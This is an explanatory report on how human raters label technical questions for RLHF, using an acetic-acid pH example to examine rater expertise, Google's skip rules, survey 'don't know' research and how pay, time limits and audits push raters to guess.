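# Annotator expertise and the pressure to pick a "best answer" when people label technical questions for AI training

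## What preference labelling is and why technical questions strain it

Preference labelling means comparing an AI model's answers and recording which one is better. Companies that build chatbots pay people to do this because nobody can write a formula for "helpful" or "well explained", but people can usually pick the better of two answers. From enough of these choices, a computer can learn to predict which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those predictions to train a better-behaved chatbot.

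The people who make the comparisons are called raters, annotators or labellers. They see requests for poems and holiday plans, but also questions in chemistry, medicine and programming. On these technical questions, one answer may be right and the other wrong regardless of which one people prefer, and the rater may not know which is right.

### From two answers to a trained chatbot

A large language model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. After this stage, it tends to reproduce the patterns in that collection, including harmful ones, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Developers then use human judgments to steer the model.

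*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of how Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, collected preference labels. A worker typed a message (a "prompt") asking the model for help with any task that text can handle, then picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. The conversation continued from there, with a new pair of replies at each turn. Workers marked their choice on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they could show a slight preference but could not call the replies equal. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences. For the rest, it recorded only which reply the worker preferred for a given prompt, and this record is the preference label. It doesn't include the worker's reasons or how well the worker understood the subject.

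For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking is an efficient way to collect pairs, since four ranked answers yield six comparisons and nine yield thirty-six. It also multiplies mistakes, because a wrong answer ranked first out of nine becomes the winner in eight pairs.

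The labels then train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the answers that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. Where several people have judged the same answers, the company has to combine their verdicts before training, for instance by majority. The trained model predicts what raters would choose, even among answers that no rater has read.

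The chatbot itself changes only after the reward model has been trained. For each of a great many prompts, the chatbot generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the chatbot's internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000, without human labels, for this last stage. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the labels.

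People also write the replies that a good assistant would give, and the model learns to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues began with it, using about 13,000 prompts, and kept the written answers and the rankings in separate datasets. Anthropic's 2022 project skipped it, so the two kinds of work can be separated, even if the same person often does both. A rater who lacks the expertise to judge a question can endorse a model's existing mistake when comparing answers, or add a new mistake to the training data when writing one.

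### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that organises data work for AI developers. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful output. Anthropic recruited on Upwork and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where roughly 20 prolific workers accounted for about 80% of the early data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic decided whom to keep mainly by reading samples of the workers' side of the conversations, guessing that people who wrote well and raised interesting topics would also judge well. Both are sensible ways to choose labellers for a general assistant, but neither required knowledge of a technical subject such as chemistry.

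Raters of this sort are generalists. Companies hire specialist raters for their knowledge of a particular field, and demand has shifted toward them. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 of the people training its chatbot Grok. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the company told them by email that it no longer needed most of its generalist "AI tutors", whose tasks ranged from annotating videos to writing assignments, and wanted people with deep knowledge of areas such as science and finance. It also announced plans to expand its specialist team tenfold, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*. Specialists are still generalists when they rate questions outside their field, as when a tax lawyer receives a question about acids.

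AI companies usually work with raters through a vendor. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this arrangement from the buyer's side. The company and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. Companies have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead because qualified people are scarce.

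The work is less clear from the annotator's side. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her work to AI. She joined Mercor, a data company that has had OpenAI and Anthropic as customers and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then wrote a rubric, a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Managers would not tell her whose AI she was training, and the project stopped two days after she started. On her next project, she graded chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the higher-paid part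 of this workforce as including professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and people with new advanced degrees and poor job prospects.

Nobody outside the companies can say which of these people rated a given chemistry question. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process and notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. This is a large part of why accounts of labelling still rely so heavily on two papers from 2022.

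### The pH of acetic acid

Suppose a user asks for the pH of 0.1 M acetic acid, the acid in vinegar at a concentration of 0.1 moles per litre. pH measures acidity and is the negative base-10 logarithm of the hydrogen ion concentration in moles per litre. A lower pH means a more acidic solution, and each drop of one unit means a tenfold increase in hydrogen ion concentration.

One of the two answers, A, is a long, fluent derivation that ends at a pH of exactly 1.0. The other, B, correctly gives a pH of about 2.9 at 25 °C and notes the value it assumes for the acid's dissociation constant.

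What separates them is one piece of chemistry. A strong acid such as hydrochloric acid releases practically all of its hydrogen ions in water. If acetic acid did the same, the solution would contain 0.1 moles of them per litre, and

pH = −log₁₀(0.1) = 1.0

which is answer A. But acetic acid is weak, and most of its molecules stay whole. The dissociation constant, written Kₐ, expresses how far the splitting goes. For acetic acid at 25 °C it is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Call the concentration of hydrogen ions x. Each molecule that splits yields one hydrogen ion and one acetate ion, so there are x of each, and 0.1 − x of the acid remains:

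x² / (0.1 − x) = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵

Since x will turn out tiny beside 0.1, the bottom of the fraction is very nearly 0.1. That gives

x ≈ √(1.8 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.00134, and pH ≈ −log₁₀(0.00134) ≈ 2.87

Only about 1.3% of the molecules have split, so the shortcut was safe. Answer A overstates the concentration of hydrogen ions roughly 75-fold.

A rater who never studied chemistry may not notice A's error, which is in an unstated assumption. Every line of A's arithmetic is correct, so checking it on a calculator would only reassure them. B relies on a constant the rater has never heard of, and its openly stated assumption may look like doubt. A search engine would settle the matter in a few minutes, but the rater would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

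The usual case for preference labels is weaker when the annotator doesn't know the subject. Lambert explains that the case rests partly on the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. This is plainly true for a poem. It is also true for the acid question if the annotator's chemistry is rusty, since they might fail to set up the equation but still remember that acetic acid is weak. But it isn't true for an annotator who knows no chemistry, because they would need to learn that fact to judge an answer as well as to write one.

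Bai and colleagues, who helped develop the method, expected human feedback to work best where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules, and they recommended tasks "as intuitive and familiar as possible". Finding the pH of a weak acid is close to the opposite, since it takes simple rules and no intuition. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. They thought other techniques might be better for teaching honesty. Lambert says more bluntly, in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook, that developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

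Labels on technical questions can still be useful. A label only ranks one answer above the others shown, so even a pair of wrong answers can be useful if one is less wrong. But in the acid example, a vote for A trains the reward model to score a wrong answer above the correct one.

### The pressure to choose

A rater who cannot tell which of two answers is better might say so if the task allows it, but working conditions can discourage this. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes US data workers facing time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics, inadequate training and loss of access to work. Instructions can also discourage it. Android Authority reports that raters of Google's Gemini were once told to skip prompts beyond their expertise, but were later told not to skip them.

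There is no established term for the combined pressure of pay, time limits, instructions and checks to choose or write a definite answer instead of admitting ignorance. This report uses the term "best-answer incentive". A given job may involve only some of these pressures. The term implies nothing about motive, since a company can create the incentive without wanting raters to guess. The working conditions are documented, but it is an inference that they lead a particular rater to guess on a particular question.

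### What a label is for

The harm a guess does depends on what the company wanted from the rater, and companies seldom say what that is. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, raters should answer as the system's designers would, because the designers have no time to judge every case. In *evidence*, a rater's judgment is a reason to believe something the designers do not already know. In *authority*, raters settle a question, as a small legislature might, because they are a representative sample of the public.

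Coyne would mostly treat whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral as a matter of extension, where a rater needs a feel for the company's taste but doesn't need to know chemistry. Whether the chatbot should take a stand on a politically contested matter is a case for authority, where choosing raters for their expertise would bias the sample. Evidence can be about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive, and then ordinary members of the community are the right people to ask. It can also be about a fact, such as Coyne's example of whether a chatbot has a medication dose right. Judging that takes some kind of credential: first-hand knowledge, reliable testimony, or expertise.

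The pH of acetic acid is a question of fact, and a rater's ignorance damages a label most clearly when the label is used as evidence of fact. A coin flip between A and B carries no information about acids. Adding raters does not necessarily help. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical argument for majorities, requires each independent voter to be right more often than wrong. If most raters who know no chemistry prefer A because it is fluent, even though it is wrong, a larger panel of them will choose A more reliably.

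Labelling the pH question requires someone who knows chemistry, even if the rater was only extending the designers' preferences. The designers presumably prefer the correct pH, and Coyne says that designers who want to track an objective standard should select raters for their ability to track it. Perhaps the rater was instead only reporting which answer they liked. That reading is fair to the rater, because such a report needs no expertise and cannot be false if sincere. But it doesn't help the user, who asked for a pH, and the reward model cannot distinguish a report of liking from a judgment about chemistry.

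InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", an instruction that Coyne criticises for leaving them unsure whose standard to apply. A rater who finds answer A easier to follow but doesn't know whether it is true must still combine clarity and truth in a single ranking. Coyne proposes splitting the judgment and giving each part to suitable people. A generalist could say which explanation is easier to follow while a chemist checks the number. This would at least keep the two judgments separate, but it costs more, and Coyne concedes that it leaves open how to weigh them when the clearer answer is wrong.

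## How a technical question reaches a rater, and when the rater may decline it

The acid question needs a rater who knows some chemistry. Whether it reaches one depends on how a company checks its raters and sorts its questions and, when the sorting goes wrong, on whether the rater can hand the question back.

### Matching raters to questions

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned firm that has supplied Google with thousands of raters, long used "generalist raters" for Google's search results. In 2023 it also began work on Google's AI products with a group called "super raters", according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Tom's Hardware, drawing on a WIRED investigation, reported that super raters needed a master's degree or a PhD.

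This degree requirement is stricter than the screening for the two 2022 projects, where OpenAI and Anthropic chose people largely for sensitivity and good writing. However, it specifies only the level of a rater's education, and the subject can be anything. A historian with a PhD qualifies, and may know no more about weak acids than a generalist. The historian is probably better at looking things up, which would help once something about answer A had looked suspicious. A chemistry entry test would better measure the knowledge the question requires. But a test covers only a few topics, and someone who remembers how to name organic compounds may have forgotten how acids dissociate.

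A person or program also has to recognise that a question is about chemistry. This is easy for the acid question, since the prompt contains "pH" and "acetic acid". It is harder for "Can I leave vinegar in my kettle overnight?", which looks like a household question, though a good answer depends on what dilute acetic acid does to metal over several hours. Long conversations are harder still, because a user may start with a cover letter and ask about a drug interaction six messages later, and a rater well matched to the first topic then gets the second too. Companies rarely publish how they sort prompts, so an outsider can't say how often a chemistry question reaches a chemist.

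Some reported assignments suggest that tasks can be loosely matched to raters' expertise. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes Accenture employees who wrote answers for Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. One day they might write a poem about dragons in Shakespearean style, and another day debug computer code. In a survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That figure covers more than subject knowledge, since a chemist can also lack training in a new rating tool. The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to fill it in. Its results may not hold for the whole industry, but mismatches don't appear to be rare.

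How a question reaches a particular rater depends on the type of vendor. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, distinguishes two types. Outsourcing firms, such as Appen and TELUS Digital, typically employ or contract workers to serve a client. Crowdwork platforms, such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, draw on large pools of online workers. According to ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, clients post tasks in bulk on crowdwork platforms and workers select the ones they want. Raters at outsourcing firms presumably have less choice over tasks, since they work in fixed teams under managers.

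Letting raters choose their tasks should help if there is enough work to choose from, because a chemist can pick chemistry questions and a tax lawyer can skip them. Two-thirds of the workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they received pay for time without tasks. A rater who has waited hours for a task may well accept one outside their expertise.

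Subcontracting also makes it harder to match raters with suitable questions, because the staffing firm may know what a rater studied, while Google knows what the prompts are about. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The contractors Alba interviewed said that Google never communicated with them directly about the AI work, and that they could reach the company only through a comments box on each task. A rater who kept getting unsuitable questions could say so there, but wouldn't know whether anyone would read the comment.

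### When the checks miss who is really rating

A vendor checks a person's identity and qualifications, but then assigns questions to an account. If a chemist passes both checks and sells the login, the vendor's records still show a chemist, and chemistry questions go to a buyer who may never have studied the subject. Repeating the identity check at each login makes this harder, but it doesn't stop a chemist from logging in and letting another person or a program do the judging.

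*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for handing their work to AI. They were supposed to give human reviews of chatbot responses without using AI themselves, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs, according to Futurism. Time tracking can show that a person was at work, but not whether they understood the answer they picked.

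The dismissals show that this happens but not how often, since a company dismisses only the people it catches. A chatbot may well be more reliable on weak acids than the reviewer, in which case cheating would improve the label. But the company then treats the chatbot's answer as independent human judgment. If the chatbot tends to make the same mistake as the model in training, the reviewer will label the mistake as correct, and nothing in the record will show why.

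### Google's rules for raters, 2023 to 2025

When the earlier checks fail, the result depends on what the rater may do with a question they can't judge. Google's rules on this are the best known, mostly through leaks.

Alba's 2023 report drew on internal documents and interviews with six contractors. The raters judged whether Bard's answers were helpful, considering qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence, and had to make sure the answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information. In its guidelines, Google asked them to do this "based on your current knowledge or quick web search". For judging helpfulness, they were also told, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". Some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes.

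This standard is sensible for many questions. But the guidelines let raters rely on what they already knew instead of searching, so a rater who found answer A convincing could skip the search.

In the guidelines, Google also asked raters to weigh how much an error mattered. In one worked example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" gave the release year of the film *Moonwalker* as 1983 instead of 1988. Google treated the error as minor because the date hardly affects an answer about who Jackson was. That seems right, but telling a minor error from a serious one takes some knowledge of the subject. In answer A, for example, a single unstated assumption in a page of correct arithmetic makes the result useless.

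Another example in the guidelines concerned evidence that a rater could use to determine the right dosages of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. It's fair to ask why a generalist was given this task, though it may have been narrower than choosing a dose. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a task in which workers received a question, the AI's response, and some AI-generated sentences with their sources, along with a warning that the answers might misrepresent the evidence. Checking a sentence against its source takes careful reading more than knowledge of pharmacology. A careful reader could catch a misquoted dose but would be much less likely to notice that the source described the wrong kind of patient.

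Google replied in 2023 that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been training the system for tone, presentation and other attributes rather than accuracy. It said it used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models", that such ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", and that it had other ways to promote accuracy.

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters were instructed to "please skip this task" if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. That month, the instruction became "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on TechCrunch's account of the internal guidance. Raters were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area.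 They could now skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping had seemed meant to make ratings more accurate by passing the task to "someone better". The objection is a good one if skipped questions did go to someone better, but whether they did is unclear from TechCrunch's account, as Engadget and Android Authority relay it. If Google simply dropped those questions, the old rule kept out bad labels without replacing them with good ones.

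A less obvious advantage of the old rule was that it asked raters about the *question*. People can often tell that a question is outside their field even when they couldn't find the error in an answer. A rater who never studied chemistry can see that the acid question is chemistry. Under the new rule, the same rater has to divide up the answers instead. They can honestly say that A is well organised and easy to follow, and that B mentions a constant without much explanation. They may also believe, correctly, that they understand A's arithmetic, but they can't see that its starting point is wrong.

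Google defended this division of labour as intentional. It said raters work on many products and give feedback on content, style, format and other factors. Their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems are working. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were only to rate the parts they understood. Google also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had released that week to test whether a model's answers are accurate with respect to the inputs provided. A benchmark of that kind can catch a chatbot that misreports a document, but it doesn't cover the acid question, which comes without one.

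The defence is stronger than the headlines suggest. A generalist can judge formatting well, and if Google kept those ratings separate from ratings of accuracy, the new rule may have done little harm. It would do more harm if the form ended with one overall score, because the rater's approval of A's layout would then raise A's score. The note would help only if somebody used it, for instance to discount the score. Google hasn't explained publicly what happens to the notes.

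Reports of mismatched work continued in September 2025, when the Guardian found that raters with no special expertise had to verify answers in fields such as architecture, astrophysics and medicine, according to Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. One rater described pressure to work faster on material about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined a newly diagnosed person sitting in a car "googling what I'm editing". These individual accounts don't show what share of raters had such tasks, but they fit the December 2024 rule, under which raters could no longer skip a task because they lacked medical knowledge.

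Google's reply was nearly the same as the year before. It said its quality raters provide external feedback that helps to measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". In standard RLHF, no rating changes a chatbot "directly", because ratings act through the reward model. Ratings that a company uses only for measurement can also matter, since engineers will tend to keep the version that scores better. This doesn't show that Google's statement is false, or that these ratings trained a reward model. But the statement is compatible with the ratings having a large effect, and in 2023 Google itself called them feedback to improve its models. The rater who worked on bladder cancer also spoke of *editing*. If she was rewriting answers for training, a reply about ratings doesn't cover her work.

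### Rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Project Lily, which became public through leaked documents in September 2026, gives reviewers more choice. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that reviewers select a task from a dashboard and then see a real ChatGPT user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. According to one guide, an excellent response should provide "helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear, natural and suitably warm style.

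According to Cox, reviewers see the prompt only after clicking on the task. Letting them choose their tasks therefore does little to match them with questions in their field, unless the dashboard shows the subject beforehand so that a chemist, for example, can look for chemistry.

Asking for a summary is a good step, because a reviewer who can't say what the user wants can't judge the responses. It would catch some mismatches, such as a question full of unfamiliar programming terms. It wouldn't catch the acid question, because a reviewer who knows no chemistry could accurately summarize it as "The user wants the pH of an acetic acid solution."

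Lily's reviewers also have a form of opt-out, since one guide tells them to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise potential safety concerns. A question about a dangerous dose of a drug might qualify, but lack of knowledge would not be grounds for escalating a question about the pH of vinegar.

The instructions from 2022 are easier to study because the companies published them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked raters to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. That rule wouldn't cover the acid question, which is clearly worded. OpenAI also encouraged ties when two outputs seemed similar in quality. A rater who couldn't choose between A and B might well have declared a tie, but a company that took this to mean the answers were about equally good would be wrong.

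Anthropic's eight-point scale ruled out ties, but a hesitant worker could abstain by accident because Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences. The scale still mixed up how strongly workers preferred an answer with whether they were qualified to judge it. Somebody who knows no chemistry might still find A *much* better than B.

These projects are old, and the companies' current practice may be quite different. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media, the outlet that reported on Lily, that it still uses human review to improve its models. But neither company publishes its current instructions for reviewers, so it isn't publicly known whether their reviewers are now allowed to decline a question for lack of expertise.

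### What surveys show about "don't know"

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer people a "don't know" option. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply that work to chatbot training in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. They argue that companies should check whether a label reflects a real preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

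In a classic 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. On many issues, for many respondents, the correlation between the earlier and later answers was close to zero. These people apparently had no stable opinion, and Converse called their answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

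Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where one person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was about 35 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, since the content gave people no real basis for a preference.

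The 57% figure applies to cases the researchers selected because the scores were inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most ratings in PRISM are empty. The researchers also sorted the cases by judging what a person could plausibly have a preference about, and others could dispute those judgments. The cases do show that people will give a score when a form requires one, whether or not they have much basis for it.

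A second dataset, PluriHarms, is more relevant to the problem of expertise. People rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. When prompts with the same meaning were worded differently, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person rated two requests for help with pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits by manipulating its boron controls, and gave the first 100 and the second 0. The first request mentioned ignoring alarms, while the second mentioned maximising power output and suppressing an automatic shutdown.

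Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a preference the person formed on the spot from surface wording. A simpler possibility is that the person didn't know enough about reactors to see that the two requests were the same, and "maximise power output" may just have sounded like good engineering. Better wording might help if their interpretation is right, but a lack of knowledge calls for a rater who knows about reactors, or a way for this one to say "I don't know what this means".

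The researchers recommend checks for consistency, such as repeating about 5% of items to see whether people answer the same way twice. This would catch a rater who flips a coin on the acid question, but not one who consistently makes the wrong choice, A, because it is longer and more fluent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repetition also can't reveal that a person has consistently understood "helpful" in a different sense from the one intended. They leave open whether these issues matter more for value judgments, their main concern, than for factual tasks.

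An "unsure" button might not fix the problem. Survey researchers object that it also attracts people who could have answered but would rather not make the effort. Jon Krosnick and colleagues examined this in 2002 with nine experiments in three household surveys. "No opinion" options appealed most to people with less education, people who put little effort into answering, and people who had reached the later questions. If the option had been filtering out empty answers, leaving it out should have made the opinions people gave less consistent over time, but it did not. The researchers concluded that offering the option might lose some meaningful opinions.

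This is evidence against a freely available skip button, and it applies quite well to questions of taste. A tired rater asked which of two explanations is friendlier can usually give a real answer after a moment's thought. The evidence applies less well to the acid question, because a rater who has never heard of weak acids can't reach 2.9 by effort alone.

### What an opt-out saves and what it loses

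The trade-off is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose that 100 raters might receive the acid question, and a company sends it to one of them at random. Twenty know the chemistry and always choose B. The other 80 don't, and they have no way to skip. If they guess at random, the chance of a correct label is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

If A's fluency wins over 70% of them, only 30% choose B, and the chance falls to

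0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

Now suppose the 80 are allowed to skip the question and all of them do. The company can keep sending it to another rater until it reaches one of the 20 and gets a correct label. On average, about five people will have to open it, and four of them will produce no label. That's expensive, and it becomes more so when fewer raters have the expertise. If only two raters in 100 knew the chemistry, the average would be over 30. A company could therefore have ordinary reasons to restrict skipping, though Google has not said that cost was one of its reasons.

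If the company discards skipped questions instead, it gets a correct label one time in five and no label the rest of the time. The labels it keeps are all correct, but it has far fewer on chemistry than on holiday plans, so its reward model has less to learn from on the questions where people most need help.

The numbers also change if the 80 half-remember from school that vinegar is a weak acid, and so choose B 65% of the time. Without skipping, the chance of a correct label rises to 72%. Three of these non-chemists, judging independently and voting, would also be right about 72% of the time, and five about 76%. With a skip button, all of them might decline the question and their partial knowledge would be lost, which is the best argument for Google's instruction to rate what you understand.

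Whether an opt-out improves the labels depends heavily on whether the people who use it would otherwise have been right more than half the time. A company can find out by asking chemists to check a sample. It should also look at who doesn't use the button. A rater who has checked A's arithmetic on a calculator and found it correct may feel sure of their choice, and so won't press a button meant for unsure people. Google's old rule had a better chance of excluding such raters because it was based on whether they had the expertise for the prompt, not whether they felt confident about the answer.

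A company could use the form to ask raters both which answer seems better and whether they know the subject. It would still get the judgment of a rater who half remembers their chemistry, and could give that judgment less weight or send the question to a chemist. Google's requirement to add a note partly achieves this. But raters who write "I have no background in this area" are admitting it to an employer who may be evaluating them, and they will think about the possible consequences first.

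## What pay, time limits and checks push raters to do

A rater who can't judge the acid question can guess, skip it if the rules allow, or spend time looking up the chemistry. Pay, deadlines and quality checks affect what the rater gains or loses from each choice. Companies publish little about these incentives, so most of the evidence comes from workers describing particular jobs.

### Pay and the clock

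Many raters in the United States earn an hourly wage. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that GlobalLogic's raters earn $16 to $21 an hour, and Popular Science reported that some contractors who reviewed Bard's answers in 2023 earned as little as $14. The median in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity was $15. In principle, an hourly wage gives raters no reason to hurry, since they earn twice as much for spending ten minutes on a question as for spending five.

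But many of these jobs also come with an "average estimated time" for each task. Of the survey's respondents, 69% had to meet such times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, called the estimated time "the almighty driver". Another recalled the man in charge of Google rating projects telling a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". A rater at the outsourcing firm Telus said the estimate also capped pay. Raters might get five minutes to review a video, even if it ran for three hours, and those who took ten minutes would earn five minutes' wages. If the job worked that way, raters were in effect paid per task, even though their wage was hourly.

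Workers on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, describe harsher terms. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. They described an on-screen timer that they had to pause even for toilet breaks. When the allotted time ran out, they could abandon the task or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, workers who also used up the overtime were paid nothing for the task. One American teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other, and the time left to earn anything was running out. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

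A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks with a target of five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay's worth of text. A rater would struggle to read answer A's long derivation in that time, let alone find out whether acetic acid is strong or weak.

Short deadlines can lead raters to skip tasks, where that's allowed, as well as to guess. More than 60% of the survey's respondents said they at least occasionally skipped or escalated a task because the estimated time was too short, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. But the tasks that take too long aren't necessarily the ones raters don't understand. Someone who thinks answer A is obviously right can finish the acid question in two minutes.

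### Scores and suspensions

Quality checks should discourage guessing, but how well they do so depends on whether raters know what the checks measure, and many say they don't. Only 14% of the survey's respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described a required accuracy rate of 97%, based on documents that didn't cover the range of AI responses raters saw every day. A Telus worker said his employer scored raters each week with quality-control tasks but trained them only on simple cases.

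Raters can lose the work itself over a bad score. In the same survey, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those had received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was locked out for three months for "violating community guidelines", got what looked like template replies from support, and returned only after a manager stepped in. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the lockout. An Outlier worker in India, who compared two models' answers to the same prompt, told AlgorithmWatch that they never received the roughly $20 to $30 they had earned before the company suspended their account for a policy breach.

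These accounts are one-sided, and some suspended workers may well have broken the rules. Platforms do have to deal with cheats, and Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said the platform justifies its silence about suspensions as a way of not helping scammers. That's a reasonable concern, because a published test is easier to game. But if honest raters don't know whether skipping counts against them, submitting something may look like the safest choice. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, used more than 35 expert interviews to study the software that monitors and evaluates data workers. It lists worker uncertainty among the software's effects, along with harsh discipline and intrusive monitoring.

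The checker may also know less than the rater. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone without that expertise had marked down their response. Workers could appeal, but managers often told them instead that "it's a numbers game" and advised them to raise their average by doing more good tasks. If a chemist was marked down for correctly choosing answer B, following this advice would leave the error uncorrected.

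### When a guess pays

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a rater earns *w* for submitting an answer. A rater who skips gives up *w* and may also face a penalty *s*, such as a worse score. The company audits a fraction *a* of the answers, and a rater caught submitting a wrong one loses *L*, which could be a deduction or the future earnings from a suspended account. The rater believes the answer is correct with probability *p*.

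A rater who answers gets *w*, minus an expected penalty. That penalty is the chance of a wrong answer, times the chance of an audit, times the loss. A rater who skips gets −*s*. Answering is therefore the better choice when

w − (1 − p)aL > −s

or, rearranged,

w + s > (1 − p)aL

In an invented example, a rater earns $5 for answering and nothing for skipping, and skipping carries no penalty. The company audits 5% of answers, and a wrong answer found in an audit costs the rater $100. A rater with no idea which answer is better has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.05 × $100 = $2.50, and guessing earns $2.50 more on average than skipping. Even a rater certain to choose the wrong answer would break even, because the expected penalty would be $5.

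The company could change this by auditing more. If it checked one answer in five, the expected penalty for a pure guess would rise to $10, and raters would do better to skip whenever their confidence was below 75%. But audits of technical answers need experts, and the company was presumably using generalists so that it could use fewer experts.

The cost of skipping, *s*, also depends on how much other work is available. It could be negative when the queue is full, because a rater who skips the acid question can earn the next $5 sooner, but skipping earns nothing when the queue is empty. If a company counts skips against raters or forbids them, as Google did from December 2024 for skips due to lack of expertise, *s* becomes positive and guessing becomes even more attractive.

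Looking up the chemistry is often the best choice for everyone, and time limits do the most damage by discouraging it. Suppose a search would raise the rater's confidence from 0.5 to 0.95. With 5% audits, it would reduce the expected penalty by 0.45 × 0.05 × $100 = $2.25. If the rater valued an hour at $15, a five-minute search would cost $1.25 and be worth doing, but a fifteen-minute search would cost $3.75, and the rater would do better to guess. If the timer ran out during the search, the rater would also lose the $5.

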